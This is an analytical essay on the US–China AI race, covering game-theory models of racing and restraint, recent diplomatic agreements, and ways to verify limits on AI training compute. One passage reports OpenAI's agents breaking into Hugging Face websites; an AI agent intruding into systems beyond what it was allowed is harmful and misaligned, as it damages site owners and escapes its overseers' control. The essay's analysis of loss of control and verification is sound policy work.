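Amodei's November essay turned the plan into an outline for legislation. He called for companies to assess the risks of their models and for outsiders to test and audit them. He also wanted embedded evaluators, a general slowing of the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors without people. Those limits would apply to the research where falling behind a less careful rival could do the most harm, but where going too fast is also most dangerous, so a government can't decide whether to slow down by looking at the lead alone.

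People who agree with Trump that any slowdown is a gift to China can reasonably argue that the US lead is too small to give any of it up. Estimates of the lead differ by months, and a law meant to reduce it by three months might reduce it by six before Congress could amend the law. Noahpinion also agrees with Anthropic that a comfortable lead makes China more likely to cooperate on safety. But these are reasons to slow down carefully and keep part of the lead, and they apply just as much to selling chips to China.

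Others think Amodei gives the race too much weight. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the idea that China will win if America slows down "complete BS". His dismissal is too confident, since China could catch up if the slowdown were long enough.

Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* makes a better objection, that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. People in Washington told her they wanted to get further ahead before they would be comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, none had a clear answer.

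Qian doesn't expect the question to be answered, because Americans who see China behind on one measure can always find another to worry about. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity is little help without advanced chips. China also trains many of the world's best AI researchers, but 87 of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025. She thinks neither advantage would matter much during a slowdown.

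A government that meant to give up some of its lead could answer her by setting a minimum lead in advance. For instance, it might limit automated research while American models were at least five months ahead, and review the limit if the gap fell below that. It would need a better measure of the gap than any single leaderboard, as well as information about models that companies had not yet released.

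## When is racing the rational choice for a state?

A minimum lead would help a government that wanted to slow down, but people who accept the race argument think it shouldn't want to. Even if all five of their premises are true, racing could be a mistake, depending on how dangerous a race would be and what China would do if it felt safe. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is a way to work out whether their conclusion follows from those premises.

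### The prisoner's dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that advocates of racing see AI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. They illustrate this with a pair of scores for each outcome, the American score first and the Chinese score second.

| | China holds back | China races |
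|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better either way, so American leaders don't need to know what China is planning. China is in the same position, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 if neither had raced. Both racing is the only Nash equilibrium here, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

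Trust doesn't prevent a race in a prisoner's dilemma, because the United States would gain by racing even if it were certain that China would hold back. Governments would have to change the incentives, for example by punishing any country that raced. If they can't, the race argument's conclusion follows.

Restraint has a better chance if the two countries face the same choice every year. A country that raced would gain one point that year, but it would lose one point every year after that if its rival responded by racing from then on. That threat works only if the country that fell behind can still respond. A race for a decisive strategic advantage might have no next round, so cooperation is harder there than in the endless contest some advocates describe.

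### What changes when racing is dangerous

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these scores are wrong and revise them in three steps. They warn readers to pay attention to the order of the scores, not their exact size. The game is the same for both sides, so listing one country's scores is enough.

| Outcome for one country | Advocates' view | A mutual race is more dangerous | Winning is worth less | Cooperation brings more |
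|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They first lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because hurrying raises the risk of catastrophe. Racing is still better whatever the rival does, since holding back while the rival races scores 0. They then lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because AGI might not bring a decisive advantage. A country now does equally well either way if its rival holds back, but it should still race if its rival races. They say that racing is therefore no longer the dominant strategy, but this is a small concession, because a country would still never do worse by racing than by holding back.

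The game becomes a trust dilemma only when the score for mutual restraint is raised from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and defects only out of fear that the other will. Supporters of the race argument can object that this change assumes cooperation would work, which they doubt.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached the same result without that step. They lower the score for racing alone only because winning might be worth less, but a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI. If they subtracted one more point for that danger, racing alone would score 2, and a country whose rival holds back would do better to hold back too, even if mutual restraint were still worth only 3.

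Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to overwhelm any army would also threaten the country that built it. They give mutual restraint 10 points and a mutual race 1. On the reading that fits their explanation, a country that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0.

Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma has two Nash equilibria, one where both countries hold back and one where both race. If both are holding back and each can see it, neither has a reason to start racing, so no one has to enforce anything. The race argument could therefore be right that no enforceable agreement is possible, and it still wouldn't follow that states should race. The two governments need confidence in each other. Katzke and Futerman don't think promises could provide it when a state's survival is at stake, so they rely on verification. In this game, an American official who announces that the United States will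 win at any cost makes a race more likely, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the announcement would make no difference.

In a 2023 article for *Time*, "AI Is Not an Arms Race", Grace instead imagined a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person is tempted to sprint because he thinks somebody else might, and he thinks he would at least do it more carefully. Sprinting makes everyone less likely to reach the riches.

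### How much trust restraint needs

In a trust dilemma, a country that holds back while its rival races still gets the worst result, so a cautious government might race even though it would much prefer that nobody did.

The amount of trust it needs depends on the scores. Let $p$ be the chance, in American eyes, that China will hold back. With the final scores from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the United States should hold back if

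$$5p > 3p + (1-p)$$

which means that $p$ must be more than a third. With the scores from Katzke and Futerman, it only has to be more than a ninth. A government that saw a 20 percent chance of Chinese restraint should therefore race on one set of scores and hold back on the other. Nobody has measured any of these scores, so calling the situation a trust dilemma doesn't settle what to do.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state should race. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States stops. It considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control of its own, no matter who controls the Chinese system. A state that cares only about its own survival takes the 10 percent risk. But if it could bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence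 below 10 percent some other way, then by the same reasoning it should stop.

The answer changes again if an uncontrolled AI would be much worse than defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this possibility but leave it out of their tables. If a country scored lower when both sides raced than when it alone held back, it would do better to let its rival race by itself. With the other scores at the advocates' values, this is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A government might then try to look reckless to make its rival back down, which would be disastrous if both tried it.

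### "Racing to the Precipice"

These games offer only two choices, but real developers also decide how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled that decision in *Racing to the Precipice*, where $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so being careful slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise.

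A team gets 1 for a safe win, 0 for a disaster and $1-e$ if another team wins safely, where $e$ is enmity. If $e$ is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if it is 1, they think a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. A high $\mu$ means that winning depends more on skill than on cutting corners.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$. But the team would have won one time in $n$ anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of $\varepsilon$. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

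$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety. With two teams that are bitter enemies ($e = 1$) and $\mu = 1$, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, it is 80 percent. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk falls to zero. Each team acts sensibly given what the others do, though none wants the disaster they make likely.

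Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make things worse. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Importance of skill ($\mu$) | Enmity ($e$) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much risk as it needs to stay ahead of the runner-up, so two evenly matched teams both take big risks. If the leader is ahead by $\Delta$, it chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, or complete safety if $\Delta \geq e$. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a large lead lets a country be careful.

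Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but not always. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With $\mu = 6$ and $e = 0.5$, the risk is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend that teams merge, because they would have to be very sure of the circumstances before recommending more competitors. Less enmity lowers the risk in all three of their cases, so that finding is a safer guide for policy than their results about secrecy.

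The model also leaves out possibilities that matter to the race argument. In the model, no team can drop out or sign a treaty, only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster, and no team would rather have a disaster than see its rival win.

### When luck affects who wins

In "Racing to the Precipice", the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states each have a performance $k$, equal to capability minus safety, and state 1 wins with probability

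$$P = \frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1} + e^{mk_2}}$$

where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant and $m$ measures how decisive the race is. If state 1 is ahead by half a point, it wins about 62 percent of the time with $m = 1$ and more than 99 percent of the time with $m = 10$. As $m$ grows, the race becomes more like the one in the earlier model.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that luck matters less and a small lead more reliably leads to victory, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects what happens when states learn each other's capabilities. They may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. Openness about capabilities could therefore make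 an AI race safer, as Kreps hopes, or more dangerous, depending on how decisive the race is.

It is unclear which kind of race AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology improves on an existing one, and more a matter of luck when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. Companies have improved AI largely by spending more on known methods, which suggests a decisive race. But if superintelligence requires ideas that nobody has had yet, a small team could find them first by luck.

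In the model, the losing state can also add to the danger, for example by releasing an unsafe AI before the race ends. The more the loser's carelessness matters compared with the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes. Each state bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival, so both are less careful than they should be.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Manhattan Project as an example of the choice between safety and speed. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay the bomb to allow more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some kept worrying until after the first test. The government put speed first partly because it didn't know how far the German bomb program had progressed.

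A big lead may also be less safe than the earlier model suggests if the rivals are hostile enough. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can use a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But according to the summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when hostility is high. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to get far ahead and then slow down, because China might take the most risk when it is furthest behind. Rendall and colleagues add that his plan requires China not to attack while the United States is pulling ahead, and American leaders to care about safety once they have won.

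### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad losing control of superintelligence would have to be before a selfish state preferred to pause. In their model, two states, one ahead of the other, each choose between racing and pausing. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth $-C$, where $C$ can be much more than 1.

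They find four possible situations, depending on $C$ and on the gap between the states:

- **Preemption:** both states race, because each fears defeat more than catastrophe.
- **Trust:** each state pauses if it expects the other to.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, but the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.
- **Safe harmony:** both pause, because racing is too dangerous for either.

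Their formulas give the following thresholds for two equally capable states. The numbers are the lowest $C$ at which a state should pause.

| Assumptions | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything and luck matters little | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The winner takes everything and luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser keeps 30 percent of the prize and luck matters little | 0.8 | 5.9 |

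A state should race whatever its rival does if $C$ is below the first number in a row, and pause whatever its rival does if $C$ is above the second. Between the two numbers, it faces a trust dilemma. In the first row, for example, a state that thought losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good should pause if its rival paused and race if its rival raced. So an advocate of racing and a supporter of a pause could agree on the stakes and the risks, and both be right given what they expected China to do.

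A leader has more reason to pause than its rival does. Suppose the winner takes everything and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states raced or both paused. The leader should then pause even against a racing rival if $C$ is more than about 1.4, but the rival should keep racing against a paused leader until $C$ reaches about 3.6. Between those values, it makes sense for the leader to pause, but its pause doesn't give the rival enough reason to do the same.

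These thresholds are probably too favourable to pausing. In this model, a state that pauses can still win the race, and if it does, there is no risk. A real moratorium would stop a country from winning while it lasted, and some risk would remain once work resumed. Roussel and colleagues also assume that the race ends when one state succeeds, but a losing state might carry on and build a dangerous AI. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

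They also argue that governments are taking the risk of losing control of AI more seriously, which would make a pause more attractive. Their evidence includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. But Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, so the trend could easily reverse.

### A break-even calculation

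The disagreement becomes clearer with a simpler calculation. Let a safe victory be worth 1 to a country and a catastrophe 0. Losing safely to a rival is worth $v$, somewhere between the two. If a policy has a risk of catastrophe $r$ and would otherwise bring victory with probability $w$, it is worth

$$(1-r)\,(w + (1-w)v)$$

Suppose restraint carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and a 60 percent chance of victory if the world survives. Racing raises that chance to 80 percent but also raises the risk of catastrophe to 15 percent. These numbers are invented to illustrate the pattern.

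| Policy | $r$ | $w$ | Worth if $v = 0.5$ | Worth if $v = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.760 | 0.874 |
| Racing | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.765 | 0.816 |

Racing is very slightly better if losing is worth half as much as winning, but restraint is clearly better if losing is worth 80 percent as much. The two policies are equal when $v$, the value of losing relative to winning, is about 0.52. Two people could therefore agree exactly about how dangerous AI is and how much racing would help, and still disagree about whether to race because one is more afraid of living under Chinese dominance.

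The highest risk of catastrophe that a racing country should accept also depends on $v$. In this example it is about 29 percent if losing is as bad as catastrophe, 16 percent if $v$ is 0.5, and 9 percent if $v$ is 0.8. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implies a $v$ of zero or less. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view. According to Katzke and Futerman, he said of the danger that worried Teller that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

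Much of the debate about China is therefore about $v$. It is low if AI would let the Chinese government dominate the world permanently, and high if the loser would keep its nuclear deterrent and catch up a year later. People who give weight to future generations usually consider extinction far worse than any other outcome, which pushes $v$ towards 1, unless they think permanent tyranny would be nearly as bad.

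The choice also depends on how much racing improves the chance of victory. With $v$ at 0.5, if racing raised that chance only to 70 percent, it would be worth about 0.72, and restraint would be better. The formula leaves out the danger of war, which would count against racing if rivals were likely to attack or sabotage a project close to success. It also leaves out deaths from diseases that an earlier AI might have cured, which would count in favour of racing.

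### If the rival is certain to race

That example assumes that China is holding back. An advocate of racing can reply that if China is sure to race, most of the danger exists whatever the United States does. American restraint would then make the world only a little safer, while making the United States much more likely to lose.

This reply is convincing on its own terms. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 18 percent if only China races and 20 percent if both countries do. The American chance of winning is 40 percent if only China races and 60 percent if both do. These invented numbers complete the earlier example:

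| | Worth to the US if $v = 0.5$ | Worth to the US if $v = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.760 | 0.874 |
| Only the US races | 0.765 | 0.816 |
| Both race | 0.640 | 0.736 |
| Only China races | 0.574 | 0.722 |

If China races, the United States should now race too, whether $v$ is 0.5 or 0.8. If China holds back, the United States should still race when $v$ is 0.5, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but should hold back when $v$ is 0.8, as in a trust dilemma. The same technology and risks can therefore produce either game.

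Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, because what one country does affects the other. If the United States races, it could frighten China into racing, as Werner also warns, or convince China that Americans would never agree to stop. If the United States holds back, it can also use other means to discourage China from racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a country should race if its rival is certain to.

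Suppose, in this example, that China will certainly race if the United States races, but might hold back if the United States holds back. At a $v$ of 0.8, American restraint is the better policy if it has at least a 9 percent chance of getting China to hold back. At 0.5, it needs about a 35 percent chance. A government therefore doesn't have to be confident that China will hold back too, but one that greatly fears defeat will need much better odds.

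The Soviet record on the hydrogen bomb and germ weapons is discouraging, as is Chinese suspicion of Amodei's call for a slowdown. But the Soviet Union was already working on both weapons when Americans considered giving them up, whereas China's government has not clearly begun racing to build superintelligence. It should be easier to avoid provoking a crash programme than to persuade a country to abandon one.

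The United States could also offer something in return. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which the country that is behind gives up a risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a deal can sometimes last without an outside enforcer, because each side would lose something by breaking it. But sharing valuable discoveries with a rival would be difficult for American politicians who think China already gains too much from American technology.

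In most of these models, each side chooses only once. Real governments can start cautiously and speed up if a rival does, which makes restraint less risky unless automated research has already put the rival too far ahead to catch.

### Most of the racers are companies

All the games between the United States and China treat each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, because a country's policy results from many smaller contests inside it. A president who faces an election within four years might race for economic gains that arrive before the vote, even if the dangers would come later and the country would be better off waiting.

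Companies do most of the racing, and a company's interests differ from its country's. If Anthropic slows down and OpenAI doesn't, Anthropic loses customers and investors, but the American lead over China stays the same. So American companies would have a reason to cut corners even if China had no AI industry. The number of teams in the "Racing to the Precipice" model is also closer to the number of leading companies than to the number of countries.

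More developers also make it more likely that one will be reckless. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and some of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to train a frontier model. But even among developers with good intentions, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to go first, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

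The contest between American companies is easier to fix than the contest between countries because the companies are all subject to one government. If Congress required every American developer to carry out the same tests, none of them would lose ground to another by being careful. Rendall and colleagues note that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom inside a country but is much harder to apply between countries. In the race with China, such a law would set the United States back by however much it delayed the leading American developers.

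A government could therefore believe that it is in a prisoner's dilemma with China and still have good reason to end the prisoner's dilemma among its own companies. In China, too, a state decision to slow down would have little effect unless Alibaba and DeepSeek complied. The Chinese government has more power over its companies than the American government has over its own, but it would have to decide that slowing them down was worth the drawbacks.

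## Could the United States and China agree to limit AI development, and check that they did?

The race argument also assumes that no enforceable agreement can restrain both sides. The United States and China have reached three sets of understandings about AI since 2024, but none limits what either can build.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Peru in November 2024, they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites this as a precedent for rivals working together against a shared danger. The promise was easy to make because neither government wanted to give that decision to a machine, and it included no inspections.

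Trump and Xi reached a broader agreement in Washington in September 2026. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for contact about AI incidents. This commits both governments to talk, but the White House did not say when the channel would open or, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), which incidents would count and what each side would have to reveal.

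In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested that a likely trigger for the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Congress has not yet passed such a requirement.

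The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on relations with China, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). It is unclear whether the meeting took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither Bloomberg's report, published in Mint as *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, nor VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* mentions a separate meeting of the dialogue.

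Both reports concern a new understanding on military AI, which Bessent described to CNBC the next day. No written statement from the talks includes it, so its content depends on his wording, which varied. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later he said that no major military operation should start without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A drone that picked its own targets during an operation ordered by a general would satisfy the second version but not the first.

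The difference matters because both armed forces want more autonomous systems. Seven weeks earlier, Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The AI would then effectively choose the strikes, even though a human approved each one.

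### What a limit would restrict

An agreement to slow development would have to restrict something that outsiders can measure. The usual candidate is the compute used to train a model, which depends on four quantities:

$$C = N \times p \times u \times t$$

Training a model takes $N \times p \times u \times t$ calculations, where $N$ is the number of chips, $p$ is the number of calculations each can do per second, $u$ is the share of that capacity the developer actually uses, and $t$ is the training time in seconds. If inspectors know how many chips a country has and where they are, they can work out the largest model it could be training.

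The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), takes this approach. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if people built it soon. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above $10^{24}$ calculations and monitored those above $10^{22}$. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 20 times the upper limit to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023, so the treaty would halt development rather than slow it. People could keep using existing models.

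Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a registered and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, each capable of about $10^{15}$ calculations a second and running at 40 percent of capacity, would take about five years to reach the banned level.

Automated AI research is harder to define. A company can train a model legally and then use thousands of copies of it to design the next one. The chips used for that work look much like the chips used to answer customers' questions. An agreement could cap the share of compute that a company uses for its own research, or require people to approve each important experiment, but inspectors would then need to know what the chips were being used for as well as how many there were. MIRI's draft would go further and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

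### Checking compliance

Some ways of checking need no new technology. Satellites can spot large data centres and their cooling equipment, and electricity records show how heavily the centres are being used. Chipmakers and customs officials already keep records of where many chips go. Inspectors could visit registered sites, count the chips and check that nobody had wired several small clusters into a large one.

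Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that many of the ideal technical solutions for verification don't exist yet, but that more access can often replace them. For instance, if no device can prove what a data centre is doing, a government can let foreign inspectors stay there. Verification therefore depends partly on how much intrusion each side will accept.

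Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips and two on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Because the layers are largely independent, a cheat would have to defeat all of them. If each had only a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, the chance that all six would miss it would be

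$$0.7^6 \approx 0.12$$

But hiding unregistered chips, for example in a tunnel, might defeat several layers of verification at once. A monitoring device attached to a registered chip provides no information about the hidden ones.

The technical layers still need work. Nvidia's recent chips can produce signed evidence of what software they are running, but a government that owns a chip can take it apart and look for a way to forge the signature. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

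Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched the training the owner had declared. If a country used 1 percent of its chips for a forbidden project and inspectors checked 300 of them, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one:

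$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

The sample can be small even if the country has millions of chips, but the method works only if every chip is on the register and records its snapshots accurately.

Inspection also creates a risk of espionage. Someone who can see everything in a data centre could steal the model, and MIRI's draft lists leaks of sensitive information among its own disadvantages. One answer, which *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) covers at length, is a sealed computer that examines a company's records and shows the inspector only whether the company followed the rules. For both countries to trust the computer, they would have to check its hardware and code together, because China would suspect an American one of being used to spy and the United States would suspect a Chinese one of giving false results.

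Governments could start with the verification methods that rely on people. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that companies' reports about themselves can't replace outside checks, and recommends protecting whistleblowers. Whistleblowing would work unevenly across the two countries, because an OpenAI engineer who exposed a secret project might lose her job, while a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about one could go to prison. An agreement could help a little by letting inspectors interview staff in private and offering asylum to those who needed it.

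### Hidden data centres and better algorithms

How easily a country could hide a forbidden project depends on how strict the limit is. The table shows roughly what a 100-day training run would need on H100s running at 40 percent of capacity, allowing 1.4 kilowatts per chip for servers and cooling.

| Calculations in the training run | Chips needed | Electric power |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{27}$ | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
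| $10^{26}$ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| $10^{24}$ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

A 400-megawatt site is very hard to hide from satellites, but an ordinary office building could hold 290 chips. Inspectors enforcing a strict limit like MIRI's would therefore have to account for nearly every chip. If a country had two million chips and inspectors found 98 percent of them, the missing 40,000 would be more than enough for a training run a hundred times MIRI's limit.

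Registering new chips would be fairly easy while a few companies make most of the advanced ones. Smuggled chips already in China, and chips from Chinese factories that foreigners can't enter, would be harder to register. But chips wear out and become obsolete, so a hidden stock would matter less each year if both countries kept good records of new production.

Better algorithms make cheating easier. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 450 in four years, so a treaty that kept the same limit would gradually stop restraining anyone.

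The parties could lower the limit on compute as algorithms improved, though that would eventually affect universities and small companies, or they could restrict the research itself, as MIRI proposes. AI researchers need a lot of compute for experiments, so a limit on compute would also slow the discovery of better algorithms, but nobody knows by how much. A ban on research is much more intrusive than a register of chips. American courts might object to a ban, and a few people with good ideas are far easier to hide than a data centre. An agreement is therefore more likely to limit AI development for several years than for generations, though that is still longer than the one or two years Amodei hopes for.

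### Breaking out

A country might also obey the rules until it was ready and then openly abandon them. With two million connected H100s, it could complete a run of $10^{27}$ calculations in about two weeks, which would give its rival little time to react. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, by comparison, was meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

Negotiators could give each country more warning if the other broke the agreement by requiring chips to be kept at separate sites without fast connections between them. Finishing one large training run also doesn't give a country superintelligence, particularly if its researchers have been forbidden to work on it for years, and its rival could resume its own work at once. If restraint is a trust dilemma, each government prefers to stay in the agreement as long as it can see that the other has done so.

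The two countries would not be equally tempted to break out of an agreement, though. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. With five times the capacity, the United States could break out much faster, although Americans usually imagine China as the one cheating. China would have good reason to ask for limits on the number of chips each side keeps, but an American government that regards its chips as its main advantage would have equally good reason to refuse.

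### Who stays ahead?

The two countries would also disagree about what kind of limit to adopt. A ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets the follower catch up. MIRI acknowledges in its draft that the proposal would give up the American technological lead. A speed limit that slowed both countries equally would keep the United States ahead, which is what Amodei wants, but China has little reason to sign a treaty that keeps it permanently behind.

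In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any such deal, and thinks the United States should be ready to seek a mutual deal by threatening to throttle Chinese AI. The threat is credible because Chinese labs depend heavily on American chips. But it could also persuade Beijing that it needs its own chips before it can safely negotiate, and Chinese officials seem to have drawn that conclusion from the existing export controls.

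A compromise might allow China to catch up to an agreed level of AI capability while both countries held back from building anything more dangerous. Americans might accept this if they thought losing control of AI was worse than living with an equally capable China.

Neither leader has proposed a limit on development. Trump repeated after Shenzhen that whoever wins in AI wins, and Bessent said in the interview about military AI that the United States "must stay ahead". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations allow. He told a panel, according to VOA, that China is harder to negotiate with because it is close enough to believe it can catch up.

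But Trump's position is less fixed than his speech against "globalist regulation" suggests. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails. After Shenzhen, Frudd reports, he announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and said they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. He may object less to a deal he makes himself with Xi than to rules from an international body. China's government says it wants the United Nations to have the central role, but its spokesman Guo Jiakun also calls the talks with Washington an "important pathway" (Yeni Şafak, *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*).

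American voters might allow more. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought too slow. People who dislike the pace of AI may still oppose having Chinese inspectors in Virginia, which the poll didn't cover.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Supporters of the race argument agree but conclude that America should go faster, while the signatories want someone to build a way for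 everyone to slow down together.

The letter asks for the option of slowing down later, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* emphasises that it doesn't ask for a pause. This helps explain how so many people with different views could sign it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government, while Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race." OpenAI responded, in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it.

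The signatories' request for tools is useful, even though a sceptic can fairly say that they continued to build the technology and that asking requires nothing of their employers. Verification equipment could take years to develop, and a government that waits for a disaster before starting would have to choose between an agreement it can't check and no agreement.

The Institute for Progress examined the letter and was not sure that slowing down would do more good than harm. But in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to pay for verification technology so that countries that distrust each other have the option of a deal. The institute's full report recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. The same researchers also want a longer American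 lead to gain leverage in negotiations. If China reads that as an attempt to keep it permanently in second place, the two recommendations could work against each other.

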